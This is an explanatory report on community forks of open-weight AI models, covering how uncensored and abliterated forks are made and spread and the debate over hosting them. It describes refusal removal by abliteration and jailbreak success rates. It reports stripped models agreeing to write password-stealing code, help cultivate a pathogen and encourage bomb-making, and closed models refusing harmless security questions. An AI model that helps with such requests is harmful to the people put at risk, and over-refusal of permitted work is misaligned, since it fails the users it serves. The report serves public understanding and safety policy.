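# Trusting community forks of open-weight AI models

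## What forks are, who makes them and how they spread

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A fork is a published model made by changing, blending or compressing the parameters of another model. Thousands of people and small groups make forks. Anyone who downloads a fork relies on both the developer who trained the original and a stranger who altered it.

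A neural network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A mid-sized language model has several billion of them and uses them to compute every word of an answer, so copying the file of weights copies the model. A company that sells access to a closed model keeps that file on its own servers. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen, put the file on the internet and then have no technical way to recall it.

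The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, asks for detailed information about a model's training data as well as open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found that none supplied this information. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion model downloads and found that the share going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The record of what went into a model is therefore often missing before anyone forks it.

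Developers first train a model to predict text, after which it will continue almost any passage, harmless or not. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, which turns it into a chat assistant. In this stage they also teach it to decline certain requests, such as help with making a weapon. This refusal training changes the weights, so anyone who has the weights can alter the refusals. Commercial services often add separate filters that screen questions and answers, but those run on the company's servers and do not come with the download.

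People find the files on hubs, which are public sites that host models for download. The largest is Hugging Face, whose *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026. The chip maker Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for almost $13 billion. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, according to Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Ollama runs a registry tied to its own program, which downloads a model and starts it on a personal computer with one command. Civitai specialises in models that make images.

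On Hugging Face, the uploader of a model can describe it on a page called a model card. The card holds free text and labels for the licence, languages, parent model and so on, and the uploader may leave any of these out. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined the records of 1.86 million models on the site and found cards for 67% of them, with a median length of about 240 words.

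Laufer and colleagues used the labels that name a model's parent to draw family trees. One of the smaller trees begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which has 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen are direct offspring. Thirteen of those are compressed copies, and only two of the eighteen, both retrained versions, have offspring of their own.

### The kinds of fork

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new examples. A producer, the person or group that makes a changed model, may want better answers about tax law or fiction in a particular style, and training on suitable examples adjusts the weights toward that goal. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while methods that need less computation train only a small set and keep the rest frozen. The network's design stays the same, and the model usually keeps most of its knowledge. But refusals are not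 stored separately from other behavior, so training for another purpose can change them too.

An uncensored fork is a model that its producer has deliberately changed, by any method, to refuse fewer requests. Some producers do this by fine-tuning. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied such models on Hugging Face and found two kinds of training data: conversations stripped of refusals, and collections of harmful material.

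Abliteration achieves the same result without retraining. It is based on a 2024 paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a request. This direction is in effect a single internal signal, and abliteration edits the weights to suppress it. The producer intends to leave everything else unchanged, but only testing can show how close the edit comes to that.

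A merge combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. Merging also needs no training. The combined models usually share an architecture, so they tend to be forks of the same base model (the model from which a fork was made, usually a developer's official chat release). Lin and colleagues identified 744 merges that included at least one uncensored model, some of which combined it with a model that was better at reasoning. Because a merge has more than one parent, its descent is harder to trace, so Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their analysis of inheritance.

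Safety-tuned forks are made when someone other than the original developer uses ordinary fine-tuning to make a model behave more safely, for instance by declining a class of request that the original answered. The large counts of forks described below started from searches for uncensored models, so they don't show how many safety-tuned forks exist.

A quantized fork is a copy that stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision. Developers commonly publish each weight as a 16-bit number. At that precision, a model with 24 billion weights takes up about 48 gigabytes, more than most personal computers can load. At 4 bits, it takes up about 12 gigabytes. Quantizing involves no further training and is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, but it rounds weights throughout the model. Most quantized forks come from repackagers, people or groups that convert other people's models into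 easy-to-run formats and republish them. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) studied 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models and found that more than half used GGUF, a file format suited to consumer hardware, although versions at full or 16-bit precision drew the most downloads.

These operations can be applied on top of one another. A file on a hub may be a quantized copy of a merge that includes an abliterated version of someone's fine-tuned model.

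### Who makes uncensored forks, and who copies them

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the research firm 10a Labs, is the most recent census of the uncensored part of this ecosystem. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 known prolific producers had published. This gave 17,727 candidate repositories (a repository is one upload with its page). OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates, in a single pass, into original uncensored models, compressed copies, merges, malicious datasets and false hits. It discarded 30% as false hits. No human validated its decisions and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate, so the totals are less exact than they look.

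A count made with GPT-5 found 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets from January 2024 to early March 2026. At least 1,055 producers made the originals, and at least 1,011 repackagers made the copies. The two groups are mostly different people, since only 24% of producers also repackage. Repackagers take what they want from producers' public pages, and 10a Labs saw no sign that they coordinate with producers.

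Most producers (61%) published only one uncensored model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. That share may be inflated because the data collection included everything from known prolific producers.

Copying is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies, and the largest made 36% on its own. That account calls itself a team, runs a partly automated conversion process and takes requests from the public on a page with about 3,000 discussions. The third-largest account has a catalogue of more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 are copies of uncensored models.

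Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but the copies are spread very unevenly. One producer's 192 originals have roughly 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's average about 1.9. A typical fork therefore has a copy or two, but popular forks exist under many accounts, so a hub achieves less by removing the original.

Repackaging is common for other models too, not just uncensored ones. The revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that three groups that mainly convert other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent Hugging Face downloads of models less than a year old. Among the most popular models, quantized versions rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. One of the three groups, a community that converts models for Apple computers, also ranks fourth among the repackagers in the 10a Labs census. The same conversion services handle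 both official releases and uncensored forks.

Producers began releasing many more originals at the end of 2025. Until then, making one took a working knowledge of a model's internals. A free tool for automated abliteration reduced the job to one command, and its use spread rapidly from November. Over the next four and a half months, producers released about 338 originals a month, up from about 89 a month over the previous 22 months. The number of producers 10a Labs had seen grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

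The tool produced a little over half of the new originals. Other methods produced about 155 a month, still well above the old rate, so the tool explains only part of the rise. This split is rough, because 21% of all originals carry no sign of the technique used.

The base models used for uncensored forks have also changed. In the first quarter of 2024, 1% of new uncensored repositories, including copies, descended from Chinese models. That share was 55% by the second quarter of 2025 and has since ranged from 43% to 51%. Over the whole period, Chinese models account for 38%, and four-fifths of that comes from Alibaba's Qwen family. Meta's Llama remains the largest Western source.

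10a Labs attributes the shift to availability, not to a preference for Chinese models among producers, and figures for the whole hub support that reading. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* shows that Qwen is the most common starting point for fine-tuned models of every kind. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's report for summer 2026, put the number of models derived from Qwen at 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. By the end of November the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the hub's autumn review. Producers of uncensored forks appear to use the same models as everyone else. They also favour small models, and 41% of the entries in the census have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a good laptop.

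### How many there are

Lin and colleagues had reached a similar total a year earlier by a different method. Hugging Face held more than 700,000 language models by June 2024, and installing one takes at least ten minutes, so they could not test them all. They screened 17,104 candidates, most of which came from searches for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of well-known models, and identified 11,598 as uncensored. That figure is often compared with the 700,000, although they did not screen most of those models.

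They linked each candidate to its parent models and training datasets. They then trained a graph neural network on 1,218 models already labelled uncensored and an equal number labelled censored, and used it to label the rest. Such a network classifies an item partly by its neighbours, so a model with an uncensored parent and a toxic training set would probably be labelled uncensored even if its card did not say so. To check the results, they sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 flagged models and judged all 84 uncensored. The sample was small, but 10a Labs did no such check.

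The two totals, 11,598 and about 12,200, are similar partly by coincidence. Lin and colleagues counted any text model that lacks safeguards, including those that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is the first version of Mistral 7B. It is an original model, not a fork, and its developer released it without moderation. 10a Labs counted only models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, plus copies and merges of those models. Lin and colleagues also included models from before 2024, but they stopped at 1 July 2025, while 10a Labs kept collecting for another eight months, through the surge that followed automation.

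A count also depends on whether it includes copies. Compressed versions make up about three-quarters of the Lin total. Without them, about 2,950 models remain, compared with roughly 4,000 originals and merges in the later census. Depending on the method, a fair count of uncensored models on the same hub can therefore be twelve thousand or only three or four thousand.

The labels that uploaders choose give a looser measure. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that more than 6,500 models in July 2026 had at least one of three tags that advertise missing safeguards. That figure excludes models whose uploaders did not use the tags.

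The methods used to make uncensored forks changed between the two studies. Lin and colleagues found 1,620 models made by training or fine-tuning on uncensored data and 548 made by abliteration. By early 2026, one abliteration tool produced 54% of new originals.

All these numbers are small relative to the hub's total. The roughly 12,200 models in the 10a Labs census were about 0.5% of what Hugging Face hosted at the time. But a share of repositories is a poor guide to a share of use, because most of the hub is scarcely used. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an August 2026 Chinese financial news article that summarised the site's summer report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

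Uncensored forks can rank among the most visible models on Hugging Face. On 28 October 2026, four of the top 30 models on the site's trending list had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, and two of those showed more than 1.7 million downloads each. The list covers a single day, so it is weak evidence about the long run.

### From developer to user

A fork made for Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, shows how forks spread. Mistral AI, a French developer, published the weights of Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Venice.ai commissioned the creator of Dolphin, a long-running family of uncensored models, to make a version that refuses less often. The creator used both fine-tuning and a direct edit of the weights. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged versions of this fork on Hugging Face, some from the same large accounts that copy hobbyists' work. On GitHub,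 the main site for sharing program code, 77 projects connect to either the fork or Venice.ai's paid service, including chatbots, coding assistants and security tools.

Information can be lost at every handover. The developer knows what data went into the model and which tests it passed. The producer receives the weights, a licence and a card. Laufer and colleagues compared parent models with derived models across the wider ecosystem and found that the parent's card was about twice as long on average. About 30% of the derived models had cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. The licence changed in 15% of cases, mostly towards looser terms, and sometimes in apparent breach of the original ones. For a fifth of uncensored originals, the labels don't show which technique the producer used.

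The repackager changes the model's format and precision and writes a new page. Any test results on the producer's card describe the file before compression. Repackaging can also remove the base model's name. 10a Labs could not establish the origin of 6.3% of its entries, and most of these were repackaged copies of models with invented names and no recorded parent.

Forks then spread into applications, and ease of installation seems to decide which ones get this far. 10a Labs linked 1,643 GitHub applications to uncensored models. Of these applications' introductory pages, 43% mention Ollama and 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. Dolphin models power 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's registry offers them by default. A programmer can install a model by name with one command, without opening its model card. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025,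 months before automation raised the supply of forks.

Applications seldom keep a model's licence terms or credit its author. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. Some licences written specially for AI forbid uses such as surveillance. When a model had a licence of this kind, the application also had one in only 4.2% of cases. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that only 5.75% of applications preserved the copyright notice of a model that had a complete one. Both audits cover popular models that declare their training data. Only about 7% of models on the hub declare any, and the results for the rest may be better or worse.

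Operators sometimes deliberately hide where their models came from. Lin and colleagues describe a paid role-play service that ran on two uncensored forks and showed them to customers under generic version names. They concluded from user discussions that the concealment was intentional.

The user may see only the name of a product, and the developer learns little about how the model is used. Someone who runs a model on their own computer needs no internet connection, and as the American public radio station WYSU (2026) reported, the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its use as the owner of a closed one can. Outsiders can detect some of this use. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that two security firms scanned the internet over 293 days and found 175,000 publicly reachable machines running open models, most of them with the same few models in identical formats. A flaw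 in one of those files would affect many machines at once, and the developer would have no list of owners to warn.

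## The case for publishing modified models freely

Producers of uncensored forks claim a right to remove a model's refusals and share the result. Companies such as Nvidia and Hugging Face argue that developers should be free to release weights, but they have said far less about what other people do with them.

Eric Hartford's 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* sets out most of the producers' case. Hartford makes the Dolphin family, including the fork that Venice.ai commissioned. He argues that people should be able to get models without alignment (the training that shapes what a model will and won't do) as well as models with it. He calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and he rates OpenAI's alignment as "actually pretty good" for general purposes. He later asked GPT-4 to write a reply and published it as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored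 Models*. He granted that both sides had some validity but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote a free tool that automates abliteration, the removal of a model's trained refusals. He called refusal training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it only "turns a model into an answering machine".

### The companies' case for open weights

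On 24 July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), days after news outlets reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says he co-wrote the letter. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026). They include Hugging Face, Ollama, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

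The signatories argue that few organisations can afford to train an advanced model, but many can adapt one. They say wider access creates more competitors, which lowers prices and keeps customers from depending on a single supplier. They conclude that governments should avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, also favours competition over consolidation in *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing, and the Future* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). He told the newsletter Turing Post that the number of people who build with AI could grow from a few million to tens of millions, perhaps 100 million.

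All this assumes that open models are good enough to compete. The International AI Safety Report, a review commissioned by the British government, put them less than a year behind the best closed models, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report republished by Michigan Public.

Critics can point out that the signatories have money at stake. Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI soon joined them, and both OpenAI and Google sell such access, so rivalry with closed developers can't explain all of the support.

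The letter's signatories also argue for openness on safety grounds. Outsiders who can examine a model find faults that its developer missed, and they can repair them or build new safeguards. Nobody outside the company can do this with a closed model, which may be breached or fail without anyone else noticing. Defenders against cyberattacks also need models as capable as the attackers'. The signatories conclude that openness may be one of the most important routes to safe AI, citing open-source software as the precedent.

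The precedent holds only if people do inspect models and their repairs reach users. Nobody can read billions of weights line by line, as a programmer can read source code. A corrected release also doesn't fix copies already on other people's machines. The signatories concede part of this when they write that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". The access that lets people repair flaws also lets them remove safeguards. Wright (2026), in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, discusses the inspection argument alongside tests in which Anthropic's researchers stripped the refusals from an open model.

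### Why the case for open weights doesn't settle the case for forks

The letter's signatories define open-weight models as ones anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run". That definition covers forks in general, and a defender of uncensored forks can fairly cite it. But the signatories never mention refusals or removing them, and the modifications they praise are adapting models to a customer's needs and developing safeguards. A hospital or factory can get those benefits from an official release or an ordinary fine-tuned fork. Someone could therefore accept every economic claim in the letter and still want hubs to take down uncensored forks.

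Some signatories may hold roughly that position. The security company CrowdStrike was among the first 25 to sign, and its chief executive, George Kurtz, told Stokel-Walker in November that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". Venice, which sells access to an uncensored fork, also signed. Hugging Face supports "responsible openness" on its policy page, along with safeguards on the platform. Huang promised in September that the hub would keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder", but did not say whether that includes people who remove refusals.

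The inspection argument does give one reason to publish uncensored forks, because a researcher can compare a fork with its parent to learn how refusal works inside a model. Andrew Arditi's team needed access to models' internals to find the signal that abliteration suppresses. Yet researchers could share such forks among themselves without offering them to everyone, so the producers need other arguments for publishing them freely. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

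### The owner's machine

"It's my computer, it should do what I want," Hartford writes. He compares AI models to his toaster and his knife, which do what he wants, and sees no reason why a model on his own hardware should argue with him.

Hartford's argument is that owners may decide what their property does, within the law. A downloaded model is software running on the owner's property, and a refusal overrides the owner's decision, so the owner may replace the model with one that complies. This argument depends on the consequences staying mostly with the owner, a factual premise that Hartford doesn't state. The premise holds when someone generates a violent story to read alone, but not when someone generates malware and distributes it.

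The conclusion is also about running a model, while the dispute is about publishing one. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that this still differs from distributing stripped models without restriction on a mass scale.

Producers can answer that a right to run uncensored models is of little use if only specialists can make them. Automation has weakened this argument. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that uncensoring a model once took a senior data scientist and now takes internet access and a laptop costing about $400. Owners who can alter their own copy have less need of a published fork, but taking published forks down would also stop fewer people from getting an uncensored model.

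### Whose values a refusal carries

Hartford's second argument is about pluralism. Companies decide what their models refuse, and those decisions reflect values that reasonable people disagree about. No company has the standing to choose for everyone, so people should be able to replace one set of values with another. "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model," he writes, naming Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims.

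Hartford explained that many open models of 2023 learned from answers that ChatGPT had written, so they picked up its refusals along with its knowledge, "like a big brother teaching little brother". He judged that ChatGPT followed American popular culture and leaned liberal and progressive. As support, he linked to a Brookings article, a report on a study, Fox News and the New York Post.

Governments shape answers too. Delangue has warned that Chinese models avoid certain topics, according to ITdaily's *Hugging Face concerned about 'censored' Chinese open source models*. That matters for the many uncensored forks that descend from Chinese models. Times Higher Education describes a Western case in which someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told its Grok chatbot to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company quickly reversed the change and blamed one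 employee.

The pluralist argument assumes that refusals express contested values and that removing the refusals removes those values. The first assumption is much easier to support for political questions than for bomb-making, which Hartford himself agrees public chatbots should refuse to explain. An uncensored fork usually removes both kinds of refusal.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels et al., 2025), a study of how 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models describe political figures, distinguishes hard censorship, in which a model refuses or gives a stock denial, from soft censorship, in which it answers but leaves out or plays down something important. A producer who removes only a model's refusals addresses hard censorship but may leave soft censorship in place. Users then get an answer to every question and may assume it is complete.

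People who modify models also have values. Hartford set out to remove biased answers as well as refusals. A reader asked in the comments how he knew which answers were biased, and whether he was just giving the model his own bias.

Hartford answers such worries with what he calls composable alignment, in which each group builds its own rules on top of a neutral model. He argues that this "must start with an unaligned instruct model", meaning one that follows instructions but has no refusals. That technical claim is open to doubt, because fine-tuning can change the refusals a model already has. Hartford is also predicting that somebody will add the rules. An early Interconnects post, using one of his models as its example, predicted that people would deploy such models once they were capable enough, whatever warning the producer attached.

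### Work that refusals block

Hartford's clearest examples come from fiction. A novelist may need characters who rape, torture and murder, as in *Game of Thrones*, but many aligned models won't help write them. He also defends erotic role-play as legal, whether or not others approve of it, and argues that wanting to know how a bomb works is "completely different from actually building and using one".

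People who study the dangers of these models also see security uses for them. Schwartz said that models without guardrails can help catch bad actors and support cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter directs academic research at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. He said that police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. The Next Web reported that Delangue told CBS Hugging Face had used an open model against an intruder in July 2026 because hosted ones "had these guardrails". He did not say that the model was an uncensored fork.

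The argument from such cases is that hubs should carry uncensored forks because official models refuse some legitimate requests, uncensored forks answer them, and the people who make those requests have no equally good alternative. The last claim is a factual one that is easy to accept without checking. A security analyst, for example, might do as well with an official open model run without the extra filters of a commercial service, or with a fork trained to answer security questions and little else.

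Uncensoring a model to fix mistaken refusals can also remove nearly all the refusals that most people would want to keep. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored about 90% on three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. After Anthropic's researchers abliterated it, Wright reports, it scored 3%, 2% and 12%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a competing closed model, but the drop is very large. A model like this will help a novelist write a villain, but it will also help other people who download it with dangerous requests.

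The International AI Safety Report describes the same problem in medicine and research, where the features that make a model useful can also help people cause harm. Once the weights are public, it is hard to tell legitimate users from malicious ones.

### Unequal access

Weidmann told NPR that with closed models, a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and he found the result intellectually stifling. His larger worry was that governments and big companies would have unrestricted models whatever rules applied to everyone else. If capable AI confers power and only the powerful have it without limits, he said, this will "lock in power structure forever". He was working to keep his tool available even if hubs removed abliterated models.

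Like Weidmann, the letter's signatories warn against leaving AI in a few hands, but they mean too few developers, whereas Weidmann meant too few people with a model that does whatever they ask.

His argument assumes that public forks would narrow the gap. They might not narrow it much, since the most advanced closed models remain ahead and producers of uncensored forks favour small models. Large open models can also be abliterated, which strengthens both his case and the objection to it. Kurtz described the result as frontier capability "available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Equal access helps people facing a hostile government, but it also helps criminals who target them.

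### The person who acts

Hartford ends his essay by telling readers that they are responsible for how they use a model's output, as they are for how they use a knife, a car or a lighter. Weidmann compared AI to a search engine and said that criminals use AI because of what models are, "namely, tools".

One argument, also made about other products, is that responsibility for harm lies with the person who decides to cause it. Someone who supplies a general-purpose tool doesn't make that decision and can't foresee every buyer's purpose. On this view, an uncensored model is such a tool, so blame belongs to the user, and the producer has no duty to limit what the model answers. This is a moral claim, separate from what the law requires of users. Producers who accept it can admit that misuse will happen and publish anyway.

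Comparing a model to a knife assumes that the model has no influence on the user's decision, which Hunter doubts. He worries less about the information these models provide than about how they can encourage people, and he described a "bubbly persona" that called building a bomb a great idea. He fears the effect on someone with no other social connection.

The argument also depends on users knowing what they are using and being accountable for it. The customers of the role-play service that Lin and colleagues found didn't know they were talking to an uncensored fork. People who run a model offline may leave no record connecting them to its output. One of Hartford's comparisons, to cars, weakens his argument here, because most countries require a licensed driver and a registered car on public roads.

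## The case for restricting forks or trusting only verified ones

Hartford and Weidmann hold the user responsible for what an uncensored model does. Their critics want someone earlier in the chain to share that responsibility, but disagree about who. Some want hubs to stop distributing models stripped of their safeguards. Others want the original developers to release only models whose safeguards survive modification. A third position comes from software supply-chain security, the practice of checking the third-party components used to build programs. On this view, anyone may publish a fork, but nobody should trust one without evidence of its origin and behaviour.

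### Keeping stripped models off the hubs

The argument for restricting hubs is that far more people would use an uncensored model than would make one. A hub saves them the work by storing the file, listing it in search results and serving it free. If hubs stopped, people with the skills could still make their own, but everyone else would have to learn the technique, find another source or give up. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, described the situation to Stokel-Walker as "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He suggested "some conversations" with sites like Hugging Face, which is milder than a ban.

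A hub that lets anyone download a file has no way to distinguish security testers from thieves, so George Kurtz's worry about intent applies to every download. Since nobody can monitor a model that runs offline, distribution is the last chance to intervene.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, bases its argument on the hubs' position in the market, calling them "gatekeepers" of powerful models, much like app stores. A rule for a few large sites is easier to enforce than one for more than a thousand producers, many of them anonymous. The comparison with app stores is imperfect, because an app store is often the only practical way to put a program on a phone, while people can move a model file to another website. The regulator's demands are also narrower than a ban on uncensored forks. They concerned models that people used to make child sexual exploitation material, and Hugging Face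 changed its terms after eSafety's warnings.

A hub that wants to restrict stripped models must first define them. The International AI Safety Report says that hubs can limit access to models trained specifically for "harmful purposes", according to Michigan Public. An abliterated model usually falls outside that description, since its producer has only removed its refusals. A strict hub would therefore judge a model by what it will do for anyone who downloads it, regardless of the producer's intent. That rule would also block a fork that a novelist uses. Its supporters have to argue that the novelist's loss is small, or that hubs could give vetted people access another way.

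The main difficulty for this view is that making a fork can be automated. The security company Alice found an exchange on a cybercrime forum in which one user asked how to get round a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended Weidmann's free tool. This is a single anecdote, but the second user shared a tool for making a fork, whereas the argument assumes that people share links to finished ones.

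### A company that sells the result

Restricting forks on hubs also wouldn't stop a company that removes models' safeguards itself and sells access to the results. Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up named after the technique, does this. At the end of August 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that Anthropic's researchers also abliterated. Customers use it over the internet, so they don't need to download it or have a powerful computer. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* quotes the company's promise of AI that "doesn't say no". A spokesperson said its models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

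Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, was alarmed by the launch and objected that American companies were "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation". Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in jailbroken versions of mainstream models. Gizmodo agreed that customers had good reason to complain, because Anthropic's Fable 5 had refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology, but judged it reckless to drop safeguards altogether.

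Abliteration launched a cheaper model for "product owners and defenders" on 23 October, days after researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. In *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*, Wright (2026) wrote that the model might also interest people other than defenders, and cited a TechCrunch report in which the company's AI agreed to write code for stealing browser passwords and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen.

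The company's site, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, uses the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned". Business customers can write their own rules for what the model may do, issue separate access keys for each project and audit its use. These controls are useful to a bank that wants to control its own staff, but they do little about a customer who means harm, who would write no rules. Because the company retains no customer data by default, that customer's conduct would also be harder to reconstruct.

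### What developers owe before release

Adam Hadley had described such a service weeks before the August launch. He directs Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet. His *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) warned of a stripped frontier model, hosted in a permissive jurisdiction and open to anyone with an account. He treated the huge size of the newest open models as a logistical barrier that disappears once somebody with enough hardware serves one.

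Hadley gives the fullest argument for developer responsibility. A model's capability limits how much it could help a terrorist, and its guardrails determine how much of that help it gives. Developers can't avoid the capability, because a model that reasons like a chemist will understand explosives, so safety depends on the guardrails. If outsiders can remove them, the release is as dangerous as the capability allows, however well the official version refuses harmful requests. Developers can't recall the weights after release, so they have to consider this risk before publishing them.

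He therefore asks developers to try to remove the guardrails from their own models and publish the results. If the guardrails can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks the right response may be "a controlled release or none". He knew of no major open-weight release that had included such a test.

Hadley says he is not arguing against open weights, which he considers among the field's most valuable developments. His organisation's pilot tests partly support him. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, was one of the two safest of the 27 systems, but two community forks complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. An open-weight model can therefore be good at refusing harmful requests, but its developer can't guarantee that forks of it will be.

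In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) similarly faulted Zhipu AI for releasing GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude. Outsiders can't edit Claude's weights, however, so part of that difference comes from Claude being closed rather than better trained. The researchers also acknowledged that the same cyber capabilities can help defenders.

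Their example of a controlled release is Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with similar skills. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 was public less than five months after Anthropic announced that programme. One developer's restraint gave defenders a useful few months, but a lasting restriction would need to bind developers in several countries.

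A harder objection to Hadley's standard is that it would in practice keep the weights of the most dangerous models private until an open-weight laboratory convincingly shows in public that it can make safeguards permanent. Hadley says none has done so, and the companies behind July's open letter don't want those weights kept private. The International AI Safety Report makes the weaker recommendation that developers evaluate their models' potential for harm before release.

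### Arditi's undecided position

Andrew Arditi's research underlies both abliteration and much of the argument that safeguards are fragile. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal signal in 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. In a 2024 post previewing the work, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they considered whether to publish it and concluded that it created no new risk, because people could already fine-tune refusals away cheaply and the developers had also published versions of the same models with no safety training. They hoped the result would inform decisions about openly releasing more powerful models and lead to sturdier safeguards.

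Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later counted about 5,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names and found the uptake surprising. In November 2026, Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn about whether the site should host such models.

The 2024 reasoning now supports both sides. If there are many cheap ways to remove refusals, taking down forks made with one of them achieves little. But the post compared one technique with another, at a time when using either took some expertise. It didn't cover a hub with thousands of finished forks, or a tool that makes a new one in minutes. The models of 2024 were also much weaker than GLM-5.3.

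### Trusting nothing without evidence

Hub restriction and developer responsibility both aim to protect a model's refusals. Verification before trust addresses a concern of the person downloading the model, who can't see what is in the file. Sonatype, which sells supply-chain security, points out in *AI Model Security* that a model with no malicious code may still have learned from harmful or deliberately misleading data. A malware scanner would miss this because it looks for code, and bad training data leaves none behind.

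A full version of this view requires both provenance, the record of which model a fork came from, who changed it and how, and test results for the exact file being offered, preferably from someone other than the producer. Both are needed because a reputable producer can damage a model by accident, and a fork that passes every test may still contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

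Users currently have to rely mostly on what a fork's distributor says about it. Abliteration says on its website that, apart from refusals, "everything else is left alone", but Hadley says that stripped models can get measurably worse. One uploader of a GLM-5.3 fork reports, from their own tests, that it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. It can even be unclear which model a fork is based on. Abliteration described its cheaper model as a version of DeepSeek's in an announcement, but Wright, whose article reproduces that announcement, also says that GLM-5.3 powers it.

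This approach calls for checking forks that the other two largely ignore, including merges of unknown parentage, quantized copies, and forks that their producers advertise as safer than the original. Its weakness is that somebody has to pay for tests on thousands of files, and users have to look at the results.

### Where the three views conflict

| Case | Hub restriction | Developer responsibility | Verification before trust |
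|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored fork with a documented origin and independent tests | Take it down | The developer should have prevented it | Publish it; users can rely on the evidence |
| Quantized copy that still refuses, from an unknown account | Leave it up | No objection | Don't trust it yet |
| Very capable official release with removable refusals | Leave it up | Control the release or withhold the weights | Publish it, with evidence |

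Verification and hub restriction can conflict because verification is meant to protect people who use forks, while restriction is meant to protect others from those users. A certified uncensored fork shows this most clearly. Suppose an independent laboratory confirms who made it, finds no backdoor, and reports that it reasons as well as its parent and answers 98% of dangerous requests. The certificate would satisfy a careful downloader, but to someone who favours hub restriction it makes matters worse, because criminals also want a model that works and has no hidden malware.

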